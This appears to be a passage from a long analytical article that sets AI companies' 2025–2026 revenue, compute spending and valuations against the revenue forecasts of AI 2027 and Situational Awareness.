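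The retention rate still gives a rough idea of where the growth came from. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion. Pro and Max subscribers probably paid no more than about 17% of that, since all subscriptions together made up that share in 2025. The customers counted in the retention rate therefore paid between $1.15 billion and $1.38 billion. At nine times that amount, they would have paid $10.3 billion to $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 61 to 73% of revenue. Most of Anthropic's current revenue therefore comes from businesses that were already paying it a year before.

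Before the prospectus came out, even optimistic outsiders expected much less. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that rated Anthropic the best business among the leading AI developers, estimated in June that Anthropic's retention was 140%, or 170% at most. At 170%, existing customers would have paid no more than $2.3 billion in the third quarter.

High retention is better evidence of usefulness than rapid growth in new customers, because a business that multiplies its spending after a year of using Claude has seen what it gets for the money. But Reuters reports that many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contract and could stop paying at short notice.

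### Dependence on the biggest buyers

In 2025, two customers that Anthropic didn't name each accounted for 12% of its revenue, or about $550 million. Both fell below 10% in the first half of 2026, but a third customer reached 11%, or about $1.8 billion in six months, according to OnlyCFO. Over the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers paid $8.3 billion, about a quarter of all revenue and an average of almost $1.7 billion each.

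The largest customers' share of revenue seems to have fallen sharply over the summer. OnlyCFO puts the top five's share of third-quarter revenue at 21%, or about $3.6 billion. That leaves at least $4.7 billion of the $8.3 billion for the first half, or 29% of revenue in that period. If the share was the same in each of the first two quarters, these five customers paid about $3.4 billion in the second quarter and only about 6% more in the third, while revenue from everyone else rose by more than 60%.

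The published percentages are rounded, so the top five's spending could have fallen slightly or risen by as much as 15%. Other figures in the prospectus support the same conclusion. According to Financial Express, no customer accounted for more than 10% of revenue over the nine months, so the one that had reached 11% in the first half must have dropped to about 9% or less in the third quarter.

Much of Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown may therefore have come from a few very large buyers. This fits Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), which says that Meta and Microsoft had spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but were now pushing their staff to use in-house tools. If so, the slowdown is weak evidence that demand for coding agents is falling, because engineers who switched agents may be delegating as much work as before. But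 it shows that a technology company with its own model can replace Claude quickly.

### Sales to other AI companies

Part of Anthropic's revenue comes from other companies in the AI business. Sales through cloud platforms are a poor measure of that part, because the cloud companies mostly resell Claude to other businesses and the sales give little information about who uses it. Reuters reports that these sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to nearly half in 2025.

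Companies that build Claude into their own products are more of a concern. Suppose a start-up charges $20 a month for a coding tool and spends $30 on Claude to run it. Its investors pay the difference, and Anthropic books $30 of revenue for something the final user values at perhaps $20. If investors stopped covering the loss, the start-up would have to raise its price or use a cheaper model, and Anthropic's revenue would fall. This risk is hard to estimate because one buyer may use Claude for its own engineers' work, for a product it sells, or for both.

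OnlyCFO thinks most of the 5 to 7% of revenue from customers who broke Anthropic's terms came from *distillation*, the training of competing models on Claude's answers. Buying answers to copy Claude doesn't automate any of the customer's own work.

### OpenAI's subscribers and its move into coding

Most of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 came from people and companies paying a monthly fee. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) put subscriptions at about 85% of OpenAI's run rate in mid-2024 and the API at 15%. Its summary calls the whole 85% consumer revenue, but in the detailed discussion that share includes the Team and Enterprise plans that companies buy.

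ChatGPT had 2 million paying individuals in July 2023, 7.7 million in June 2024 and 15.5 million in January 2025, by FutureSearch's count. At the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus, 15.5 million subscribers would bring in $3.7 billion a year, a little over 60% of OpenAI's run rate at the time. At least 125,000 people paid $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro, which adds about $300 million a year. Business seats grew faster, from 150,000 in January 2024 to over 2 million in February 2025.

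Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, so OpenAI's user count is a poor guide to its revenue. In 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which could bring in money from free users. Rijo found no mention of advertising in Anthropic's prospectus. Advertising revenue would help OpenAI pay for compute, but it would be even weaker evidence of automation than subscription revenue, because advertisers pay to reach people regardless of what they use ChatGPT for.

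The 85–15 split probably no longer describes OpenAI. The company would need about 208 million subscribers paying $20 a month to reach its autumn 2026 run rate of $50 billion from those subscriptions alone, more than 13 times as many as it had in January 2025. FutureSearch's central forecast was 62 million subscribers by the middle of 2027, who would bring in about $15 billion a year. Unless ChatGPT has far more subscribers than that forecast, most of OpenAI's revenue must now come from businesses, developers, more expensive plans and newer products.

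Daily usage of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold between early August and late October 2026, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI's revenue run rate rose much less over that period, from a little over $40 billion to about $50 billion. If Codex's revenue also grew tenfold and OpenAI's other revenue did not fall, Codex was earning at most about $1.1 billion a year in August, because nine times that amount would account for the company's entire increase. Either Codex was still a small business in the summer or its new users pay little extra for it. Flat-fee plans make the second explanation plausible, and OpenAI may be accepting low revenue for now to win programmers from Anthropic.

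### Does paying by the token measure work?

Revenue from agents is a better measure of automation than revenue from chat subscriptions, but customers can use tokens without getting useful work done. Early in 2026, some companies went through a craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Hindustan Times reports that many have since begun to watch their AI spending more closely and to limit what each engineer can use. Some of Anthropic's revenue growth in the first half of the year may therefore have come from wasteful use.

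Cheaper models distort the figures in the other direction. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5. A customer that switched and kept its spending the same would get about 67% more tasks done, but Anthropic's revenue from that customer would not change. Savings will vary with the task.

Customers also move to new models quickly. Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions less than about six months old, according to OnlyCFO. Some of those customers had little choice, because Anthropic retires old models, but businesses still seem to pay mainly for what the newest models can do. A company that stopped improving its models could lose much of its revenue within a year.

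Anthropic's own use of Claude brings in no revenue, but it has grown much faster than sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports that in April 2026 this use, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, for the first time. Its value grew more than 250-fold between January and September, doubling about once a month, while quarterly revenue grew 3.6-fold between the first and third quarters.

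Anthropic pays only the cost of running Claude, so its employees can use it for tasks that wouldn't be worth the full price to a customer. The amount they use it therefore doesn't mean that Claude does more of Anthropic's work than they do.

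## What did AI 2027 predict, and how does it compare?

AI 2027 gives OpenBrain, its fictional leading company, a revenue run rate of about $18 billion at the end of 2025, $55 billion at the end of 2026 and about $100 billion by the middle of 2027. The real leader's revenue has stayed ahead of these figures so far. OpenAI ended 2025 at just over $20 billion, and Anthropic passed $55 billion between late May and the end of July 2026, five to seven months earlier than in the scenario. The scenario's figures for compute spending and company valuations have been less accurate.

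### What the $45 billion and the $55 billion measure

People quote both $45 billion and $55 billion as AI 2027's revenue forecast for 2026. The $55 billion is a run rate for the end of the year, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The $45 billion is revenue for the whole year. It comes from *Compute Forecast*, a supplement by scenario co-author Dean (2025), which lists OpenBrain's "annual revenue" as $14 billion for 2025, $45 billion for 2026 and $140 billion for 2027. The list begins with OpenAI's actual revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024. Those are calendar-year totals, so the later entries should be too. The supplement also gives a run rate of $50 billion for the end of 2026, slightly lower than the scenario's $55 billion.

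AI 2027's yearly revenue totals and run rates don't match well. If OpenBrain's run rate grew at a constant percentage rate from $18 billion to $55 billion, the company would earn about $33 billion over the year. To earn $45 billion from the same starting point, it would have to end 2026 at a run rate of about $90 billion.

The figures for 2027 have a similar problem. If OpenBrain's run rate grew from $55 billion to $100 billion by the end of June, it would earn about $38 billion in the first half of the year and need another $102 billion in the second half to reach $140 billion. Its run rate would then have to be about $365 billion by December. Dean probably estimated the run rates and annual totals separately. He may have intended revenue to take off in 2027, when AI 2027 expects AI progress to speed up sharply, but the 2026 figures don't match either, and the scenario has no similar speedup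 that year. The $45 billion total for 2026 is therefore a harder target than the $55 billion run rate, and a company could reach the run rate but miss the total.

### OpenBrain and the real companies

The table compares run rates. AI 2027 gives figures for OpenBrain at the end of 2025, the end of 2026 and the middle of 2027. The figures marked "about" for dates in 2026 assume steady growth between those dates.

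| Date | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $18 billion | Over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| End of July 2026 | about $35 billion | Over $40 billion (August) | $65 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $46 billion | about $50 billion | $81 billion |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion | $50 billion | – |
| End of 2026 | $55 billion | – | – |
| Middle of 2027 | $100 billion | – | – |

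Anthropic was at $81 billion at the end of October, about six months before OpenBrain reaches that figure in the scenario, at the end of April 2027. To match OpenBrain in the middle of 2027, Anthropic needs to grow by only 23% in eight months. It would still be ahead if it booked cloud sales net of fees. Even the larger of the two estimates of those fees, 17%, would leave it at $67 billion in October, nearly 50% above OpenBrain.

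In late November, OpenAI's revenue was almost exactly what AI 2027 projected for OpenBrain, even though OpenAI ranked second in revenue and had not grown for two months. AI 2027 has only one company earning this much, with its rivals three to nine months behind in AI development. In reality, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at nearly three times OpenBrain's rate.

The result is similar for recognised revenue, but the margin is smaller. OpenAI reportedly took in $13 billion in 2025, compared with Dean's $14 billion. Anthropic recognised $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its sales stayed at October's pace through the fourth quarter, it would finish the year with about $53 billion, nearly a fifth more than Dean's $45 billion. Subtracting cloud fees would reduce this to $49 billion using the smaller estimate of those fees, or to $44 billion, just below Dean's figure,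 using the larger.

OpenAI will probably miss Dean's yearly figure of $45 billion. Sacra's *OpenAI* (2026), a profile from an investment research firm, puts the company's first-quarter revenue at $5.7 billion. Adding $6.7 billion for the second quarter and $10 billion for the third gives $22.4 billion for the first three quarters. A fourth quarter at a steady run rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, for a total of about $35 billion. That is 22% below Dean's figure but slightly more than the $33 billion implied by the scenario's run rates.

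AI 2027's prediction of $140 billion in revenue for 2027 can't be checked yet, but the leading company, Anthropic, no longer needs unusual growth to reach it. If Anthropic ended 2026 at a run rate of $90 billion, it could bring in $140 billion in 2027 if that run rate grew about 2.3-fold over the year. Its run rate grew ninefold in 2025 and ninefold again in the first ten months of 2026.

### A forecast of tripling

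Growth from $18 billion to $55 billion is just over threefold. OpenAI's run rate roughly tripled in 2024, before the scenario came out, and again in 2025. Dean built his yearly figures by extrapolating from OpenAI's past revenue and assuming growth would slow gradually, from 3.5-fold in 2025 to 3.2-fold in 2026 and 3.1-fold in 2027. He expected AI agents sold as "drop in remote workers" to keep growth from slowing faster.

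AI 2027's revenue path up to the end of 2026 depends very little on AI automating research. Someone who expected AI to remain an ordinary, if very successful, software product could have made the same forecast by assuming that OpenAI's revenue would keep tripling. Reaching $55 billion early is good evidence that customers want the product, but it does not confirm that AI will automate research, which is the part of AI 2027 that most people doubt. Revenue stalling at $25 billion would have been more informative, because OpenBrain could not have paid for its compute.

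Even so, tripling for three more years seemed implausible to some readers in 2025. *Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique from that April, objected that $140 billion in 2027 was far more than OpenAI expected, since the company's own forecast didn't pass $125 billion until 2029. Companies have reason to give investors optimistic forecasts, so a forecast that reaches that level about two years earlier needs a good explanation.

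The AI 2027 team replied that OpenBrain was not OpenAI and should be compared with the highest earner among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's AI business and others. They also described the scenario as one of the faster plausible outcomes and agreed that $140 billion was too high as a middle estimate. A commenter called romeo, evidently Dean, argued that the revenue was very plausible if AI became as capable as the scenario assumed, because subscription businesses already earn around $100 billion. The critic had also assumed AI that capable, but expected large companies to take much longer to buy and adopt it.

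On the main point, AI 2027 has done better than its critic. OpenAI's forecast was a poor guide to the most an AI company could earn, and OpenAI soon raised it. Internal documents had projected $100 billion in yearly revenue for 2029, according to The Daily Upside, but by November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was talking about $100 billion in 2027, as Ma (2025) reported in Fortune. In February 2026, OpenAI projected more than $280 billion for 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

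The same objection would have seemed just as strong at the start of 2026. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for revenue to grow about 2.2-fold that year and Anthropic for fourfold growth at most. Based on their 2025 revenue, that would be about $29 billion for OpenAI and $18 billion for Anthropic. Both figures are far below Dean's $45 billion, but Anthropic passed $18 billion in July.

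The reply makes the forecast easier to meet, because the highest of several companies' revenues will usually grow faster than the revenue of a company chosen in advance, and Dean chose his numbers by extending OpenAI's trend alone. A stricter test would compare the forecast with OpenAI's revenue only. OpenAI would pass on run rate and probably fail on the year's revenue. It is also somewhat unclear which company corresponds to OpenBrain, which leads in AI research in the scenario, since the company with the best research may not have the most revenue.

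The critic's other arguments have had mixed results. One was that the revenue plan behind the scenario gave OpenAI a near-monopoly on agents, even though OpenAI had no large technical lead and businesses buy software differently from consumers. This was a good point, since Anthropic took much of the market for coding agents.

The critic also argued that investors would not pay for the research. The critic calculated that if a leading company's research spending kept growing as the scenario assumed, it would reach $183 billion in 2028, more than all the venture capital invested in enterprise software worldwide in 2024. So far, investors have provided the money. Sacra puts OpenAI's total funding at $178 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale. But OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns, so the critic could still be right about OpenAI.

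### FutureSearch's route to $100 billion

The forecasting company FutureSearch co-wrote parts of AI 2027. Its *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025) describes how the scenario could come true, with OpenAI growing from a revenue run rate of about $7 billion in early 2025 to about $100 billion by June 2027. FutureSearch's actual forecast, made in May 2025, was $39 billion for mid-2027, with an 80% chance of a figure between $11 billion and $70 billion.

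| Source of revenue | Early 2025 | Mid-2027 | Growth | Share in mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8-fold | 15% |
| Enterprise tools | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6-fold | 18% |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125-fold | 66% |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3-fold | 100% |

FutureSearch's text gives a total of $99 billion for June 2027, $4.5 billion more than its table. The table's early 2025 column also adds up to $0.4 billion less than the $7 billion in the text. FutureSearch may have left API sales out of the table but kept them in the totals, which would explain both gaps. It considered the API as a fourth source of revenue but rejected it as a major driver of growth, and the $0.4 billion gap is close to its estimate of OpenAI's API revenue in mid-2024.

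In this plan, enterprise tools help an employee do a job, while agents do most or all of it with little supervision. FutureSearch described five kinds of agent: personal and executive assistants, customer service representatives, knowledge workers such as analysts, software engineers, and researchers. An employer might pay a large fraction of a worker's salary for an agent that replaced them, much more than anyone pays for a chatbot. At a hypothetical $2,000 a month per agent, $62.6 billion in annual revenue would require about 2.6 million agents.

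FutureSearch also found that the record time for a company to reach $100 billion in revenue was falling by about 40% per decade. Dean reports that growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in four years would be the fastest ever, but in line with that trend. Anthropic, which now leads, has grown from $1 billion to $81 billion in 22 months, faster than the historical trend implied.

FutureSearch seems to have been right that agents would provide most of the growth. If coding makes up half of Anthropic's revenue, which is only a guess, the company was earning about $40 billion a year from it in October 2026. Coding is only one of the five kinds of work in FutureSearch's plan, though, and the other four are well behind. Outside coding, large organisations pay less than $75 a month per person for Claude, which is a price for an assistant rather than a replacement for an employee.

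FutureSearch was wrong to dismiss the API, at least as a way to sell agents. It expected companies to buy agents as finished products, but many pay by the token, and customers who paid by use provided 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. An agent sold this way would count as API revenue in one set of figures and as agent revenue in another. The mistake was therefore mostly about how customers would pay, which doesn't affect the scenario's total.

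Consumer subscriptions have probably done better than the plan assumed, even though the April 2025 critique found that FutureSearch's estimate of 27 million subscribers was too high at the time, when the actual number was 20 million. Sacra puts the enterprise share of OpenAI's revenue at more than 50%. At a run rate of $50 billion, the rest would exceed $14.5 billion unless the enterprise share were above 71%. The comparison is loose because some of the rest may come from advertising and other new products.

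By late 2026, FutureSearch no longer treated OpenAI reaching roughly $100 billion as a special case. Its newer forecast has a central estimate of a $95 billion run rate by mid-2027, which would require OpenAI to nearly double its November figure in seven months.

### Compute spending

Dean measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same processing power. OpenBrain uses an average of 1 million in 2025, 4 million in 2026 and 15 million in the last three months of 2027, when it has 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute and draws about 10 gigawatts of power. Its compute grows 3.4-fold a year, but its spending grows only about 2.4-fold a year because compute gets cheaper.

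The supplement has two sets of spending figures. A table of OpenBrain's finances gives $16 billion for 2025, $40 billion for 2026 and $100 billion for 2027. Another table, which divides compute by use, gives $12.5 billion, $30 billion and $120 billion for the same years. Dean doesn't explain the difference, so a fair comparison has to use the range between the two figures for each year.

These are costs for a single year and are much smaller than the cost of building the data centres. In a note to its main scenario, AI 2027 describes OpenBrain's data centres in late 2025 as containing the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, drawing 2 gigawatts and having cost $100 billion so far. Dean, one of the co-authors, assumes that chips last about four years, so equipment worth $100 billion would cost about $25 billion a year to use.

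OpenAI seems to be spending at least as much as OpenBrain in 2026. Its revenue and operating losses imply total operating costs of $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third, or about $75 billion a year. OpenAI would match Dean's $40 billion if compute made up slightly more than half of those costs, and would reach $50 billion if compute made up two-thirds. The rest goes on staff, marketing and other costs, which seem unlikely to be large enough to leave less than $30 billion for compute.

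Anthropic has spent less on compute than OpenBrain does in the scenario. It spent about $5.6 billion in the second quarter, based on its revenue of $11.56 billion, which was 2.08 times its compute bill. OpenBrain averages $7.5 billion to $10 billion per quarter in 2026. The gap may be closing, because Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, due in the twelve months from October 2026. OpenBrain would spend about $85 billion in the same twelve months (roughly $10 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and $75 billion in the first three quarters of 2027). Anthropic could also sign more short-term contracts in that period.

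No company has matched both OpenBrain's revenue and its compute spending in AI 2027. Anthropic has more revenue than OpenBrain but spends less on compute, while OpenAI probably spends more on compute than OpenBrain but will book less revenue in 2026. The scenario's table of OpenBrain's finances implies about $1.13 of revenue for every dollar spent on compute in 2026 and $1.40 in 2027. Anthropic was well above both figures in the spring of 2026. OpenAI probably earns less than $1 per dollar of compute, since its revenue covers slightly less than half of all its costs.

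Anthropic managed this partly because it earns so much from the compute that serves customers. It used less than a third of its compute for customers in the first half of 2026, similar to OpenBrain's 28% for the year. By Dean's figures, OpenBrain earns $2.20 for each dollar it spends on serving customers in 2024, about $5.40 in 2026 and $7 in 2027. If Anthropic's share was the same in the second quarter as in the first half as a whole, it earned more than $6 per dollar that quarter. A company can therefore match OpenBrain's revenue with a smaller compute budget, but that leaves less compute for research.

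The companies' spending plans for later years are as large as anything in AI 2027. By November 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending $1.4 trillion on compute over eight years, according to The Daily Upside. That averages $175 billion a year, more than OpenBrain spends in 2027, although OpenAI may spend most of it near the end of that period. Ma reports that when an interviewer asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could pay for this, he said OpenAI was earning "well more" than $13 billion.

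In February 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, except possibly in the size of training runs. It estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain finishes a run four times the size of its previous one in February 2026. The AI Futures Project was very unsure of its estimate because companies say so little about training. If the estimate was right, companies were buying compute about as fast as the scenario assumed but using it differently.

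### Valuation

OpenAI's valuation has risen more slowly than that of OpenBrain, the leading company in AI 2027. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. OpenBrain reaches $500 billion in June 2025 and $1 trillion by April 2026. OpenAI's valuation was still $852 billion in July 2026, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), which also reports that Altman refused to go public that year for less than $1 trillion.

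The AI Futures Project valued OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, at $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Eli Lifland later gave $3 trillion for December in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts. Anthropic went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, which is 60% of the first figure and half of the second. If OpenBrain's value rose steadily after April, it would pass $1.5 trillion in July or August, which would put Anthropic, the real leader, three or four months behind.

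Investors value AI companies at a lower multiple of revenue than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain's valuation at the end of 2026 is at least 45 times its run rate, while Anthropic's offer price was about 18 times its October run rate. At OpenBrain's multiple, Anthropic would have been worth more than $3.6 trillion. A share price depends on expected profits, so the lower multiple suggests that investors expect much less growth than AI 2027 describes, or doubt that revenue will turn into profit. They could be wrong, and some may be more worried about competition than about the pace of AI. But the valuations give no sign that the market expects anything like the scenario's 2027.

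### How the authors graded themselves

The AI Futures Project grades each prediction by its "pace of progress". If OpenBrain takes three months to reach some level and the real world takes six, the pace is 0.5. A prediction can therefore get a low grade even if its number proves right, because the real world took longer to reach it.

In February 2026, AI 2027's authors estimated that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They found that revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, comparing OpenAI's $20 billion with $18 billion for the fictional OpenBrain. They graded valuation at 44%. Lifland said in comments on Second Thoughts that the revenue and valuation grades averaged 80%, which implies a revenue grade of about 116%. Other forecasters' revenue predictions were much too low. Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 predicted only about half of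 the leading companies' combined revenue, according to the AI Futures Project.

Lifland wrote in the spring that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuation was now about on trend. The valuation claim relied on private trading in the companies' shares, which valued both OpenAI and Anthropic at slightly above $1 trillion. Neither company had reached $1 trillion in an official funding round. Anthropic's share sale later supported the valuation from private trading, but by November OpenBrain was worth more than $2 trillion in the scenario.

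In its August update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90% of the scenario's. Part of the increase may come from changes in method, since the update dropped some older predictions, including several about benchmarks in mid-2025. Revenue's pace was well above that range. Anthropic was at $65 billion at the end of July, a level OpenBrain doesn't reach in the scenario until late February 2027. Anthropic's revenue thus put it almost 23 months into the scenario only 16 months after April 2025, about 140% of the scenario's pace.

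AI 2027 has done much worse on a measure closer to its main claim, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. In the February grading, this measure had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace. Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo consider that figure misleadingly harsh. They now think they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote the scenario, and that the speed-up has since grown at roughly the rate they expected, from a lower starting point. In August the speed-up was still far behind most other measures. By then AI 2027 was furthest off on public attention to AI, where the survey chosen as a measure showed no progress.

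## Was the forecast of $100 billion by 2026 right?

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a short-timeline scenario that preceded AI 2027, also depended on revenue. In it, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and suggested that a large technology company could be earning AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026. No single company had reached that rate by then. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached it about a month late, and the generative AI industry as a whole probably reached it half a year early.

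### What Aschenbrenner forecast

Aschenbrenner asked when a single "big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" would reach a $100 billion run rate from AI, counting both finished products and API sales. Those companies each had total revenue of roughly $100 billion to $300 billion a year, so AI would have become a very large part of the business. The shorthand "$100 billion of AI revenue by 2026" doesn't require one company to earn it all, so it is much easier to meet.

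He took the growth rate from press reports about OpenAI. In August 2023, *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023) reported revenue equivalent to just under $1 billion a year. Six months later, *OpenAI on track to hit 2bn revenue milestone as growth rockets* (The Irish Times, 2024) put the run rate at $2 billion. These figures suggest that revenue was doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year. But the second article says OpenAI had already reached $2 billion in December, which would make the doubling time closer to four months. SiliconANGLE (2024) cites a lower figure for the end of 2023, $1.6 billion, which would make the doubling time about six months again.

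Aschenbrenner measured a few months of growth soon after OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* estimates that revenue grew at a pace of 13.8-fold a year between March and December 2023, then 3.2-fold a year until August 2025. The slowdown was hard to see when he wrote. Doubling every six months from $2 billion a year in February 2024 gives about $3.2 billion by mid-June, and FutureSearch (2024) estimated that OpenAI was at $3.4 billion that month. By August, OpenAI was slightly behind the trend, with monthly revenue of $300 million, or $3.6 billion a year, against $4 billion. By the end of 2025, it was at a little over $20 billion, against $27 billion on the trend.

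Aschenbrenner extrapolated from OpenAI's past growth to a technology giant's future revenue, supposing a run rate of $10 billion in early 2025 and doubling it every six months. He called this extrapolation very naive. His assumptions also point to late summer or autumn of 2026, slightly later than the mid-2026 date he gave. Growing from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 3.3 doublings, or 20 months. A company at $10 billion on January 1, 2025 would reach $80 billion at the start of July 2026 and $100 billion at the end of August. If it started from $10 billion at the end of March, it would reach $100 billion in late November.

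### Why the forecast mattered to his argument

Aschenbrenner expected companies to build ever larger clusters of AI chips, reaching $1 trillion for a single cluster by the end of the decade, and he expected AI revenue to pay for them. He described a boom led by investment, in which a company orders chips years before it can sell what they produce, then places a bigger order if the last one pays off. He thought a cluster costing billions in 2024 would easily pay for itself if the AI revenue of Microsoft and OpenAI stayed on course for $10 billion a year.

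If AI revenue reached a $100 billion run rate, AI would be the main source of growth at America's largest companies, their share prices would rise, and each would be willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Aschenbrenner thought total AI investment could reach $1 trillion a year by 2027.

He gave an example of how a company might earn the money. Microsoft Office had about 350 million paid subscribers, and he asked whether a third of them would pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, which would bring in $140 billion a year. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it had over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for Office. Even at $100 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $36 billion a year.

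In a footnote, Aschenbrenner warned that revenue might lag until AI agents worked well, then jump. Businesses would have to rearrange their work to get much out of a chatbot, he reasoned, but they could give tasks to an agent almost as they would to a new colleague. Something like this happened at Anthropic, whose revenue rose sharply in early 2026 after its coding agents improved, but not at the companies he had named. The caveat also makes the forecast harder to prove wrong, since it allows for both slow growth and a sudden jump.

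### How much do the technology giants earn from AI?

Microsoft's AI revenue is the best test of the forecast as written. In April 2026, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company's AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year, The American Bazaar reported. At that rate of growth, it would have reached about $45 billion by mid-2026, less than half of the forecast, and would reach $100 billion in mid-2027, a year later than forecast.

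The forecast failed for Microsoft because the company's AI revenue grew 2.2-fold a year instead of fourfold, not because it started too low. Nadella had put that revenue at $13 billion in January 2025, above the $10 billion that Aschenbrenner assumed. Doubling every six months from there would have brought it to $104 billion by July 2026.

Microsoft has published little to update the $37 billion figure. Its cloud business, Azure, brought in $33.17 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). That is an annual rate of more than $130 billion, but it includes ordinary storage, databases and computing. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that follows the company, noted in October 2025 that Microsoft had stopped disclosing how much AI contributes to Azure's growth.

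Microsoft's published totals still rule out an AI run rate of $100 billion by September, even on a generous assumption. Its total cloud revenue, which includes Azure and the business versions of Office, was $63.9 billion in that quarter. That was 30% more than a year before, an increase of $59 billion at an annual rate. Microsoft's AI run rate in September 2025 was probably about $25 billion, based on the April figure and its growth rate. If all the cloud growth since then had come from AI, the AI run rate would be $84 billion.

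Some of Microsoft's AI revenue probably isn't the kind Aschenbrenner had in mind, either. Nadella's figure covers AI models that customers run on Azure as well as Copilot products. On the July call, Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its $214 billion in annual cloud revenue came from customers other than the leading AI developers. Those developers, including OpenAI, therefore paid Microsoft more than $21 billion. If Microsoft counts that money as AI revenue, around half of the $37 billion could be rent for computing capacity, which OpenAI pays out of its sales and its investors' money.

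Amazon said in July 2026 that its AI cloud business and its chip business had each passed a $25 billion run rate and were at least doubling every year, according to Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026). The two probably overlap, because customers use Amazon's chips mainly by renting them through its cloud. Even if they don't, the two minimums add up to $50 billion, half of the forecast. Amazon Web Services as a whole has a $184 billion run rate, but that figure, like Azure's total, includes cloud revenue that doesn't come from AI.

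Judging by industry estimates, neither Google nor Meta has sold $100 billion of AI products. Both could claim higher figures if they counted advertising that AI helps them sell, but Aschenbrenner was writing about AI products.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the whole industry

Exponential View's estimate of $175 billion for generative AI in June 2026 is the broadest of these measures. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* says that Exponential View's team reached its totals by building financial models of more than 1,000 companies from their filings and then removing the double counting.

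Removing double-counted revenue makes a large difference to the total. Suppose a customer pays a software firm $100, the firm pays Anthropic $60 for Claude, and Anthropic pays Amazon $30 to run it. The three companies report a total of $190 in AI revenue, but the customer has spent only $100. Adding Microsoft's and Amazon's AI revenue to OpenAI's and Anthropic's double-counts money in the same way.

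OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a combined annual rate of roughly $80 billion by mid-June. That leaves about $95 billion of the estimated $175 billion for all other AI businesses in the world, including Google and Meta. None of them could have passed $100 billion without counting revenue that the estimate assigns to another company.

The industry's annual run rate probably passed $100 billion around the end of 2025. The Business Engineer estimates the industry's revenue over the previous twelve months at $110 billion. If that figure and the $175 billion run rate are from about the same date, revenue was growing roughly 2.75-fold a year, and the run rate would have reached $100 billion in about December. The date is uncertain because both numbers are estimates.

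| Whose revenue | Run rate near mid-2026 | When it reached $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One technology giant (Microsoft) | About $45 billion, if growth held | Mid-2027, if growth holds |
| One AI company (Anthropic) | $65 billion at the end of July | Not by the end of October, at $81 billion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | About $105 billion in August | About early August 2026 |
| The generative AI industry | About $175 billion in June | About the end of 2025 |

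Anthropic would reach $100 billion in mid-December if it kept growing at October's 14% a month, or in late January 2027 if it grew at its average pace since July. That would be five to seven months later than forecast.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate reached $100 billion about a month later than Aschenbrenner forecast, or possibly not until September if Anthropic's cloud sales are booked net. His growth rate was almost exactly right for the two companies together. By You and Bye's figures, their combined run rate doubled about every five and a half months between the start of 2024 and August 2026. But he had based the rate on OpenAI alone. OpenAI's growth slowed, and Anthropic, which he hadn't named in this forecast, made up the difference. Applying his rate only to OpenAI would have given $96 billion by the end of November 2026, nearly twice the actual figure.

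### Is an error of a factor of two small?

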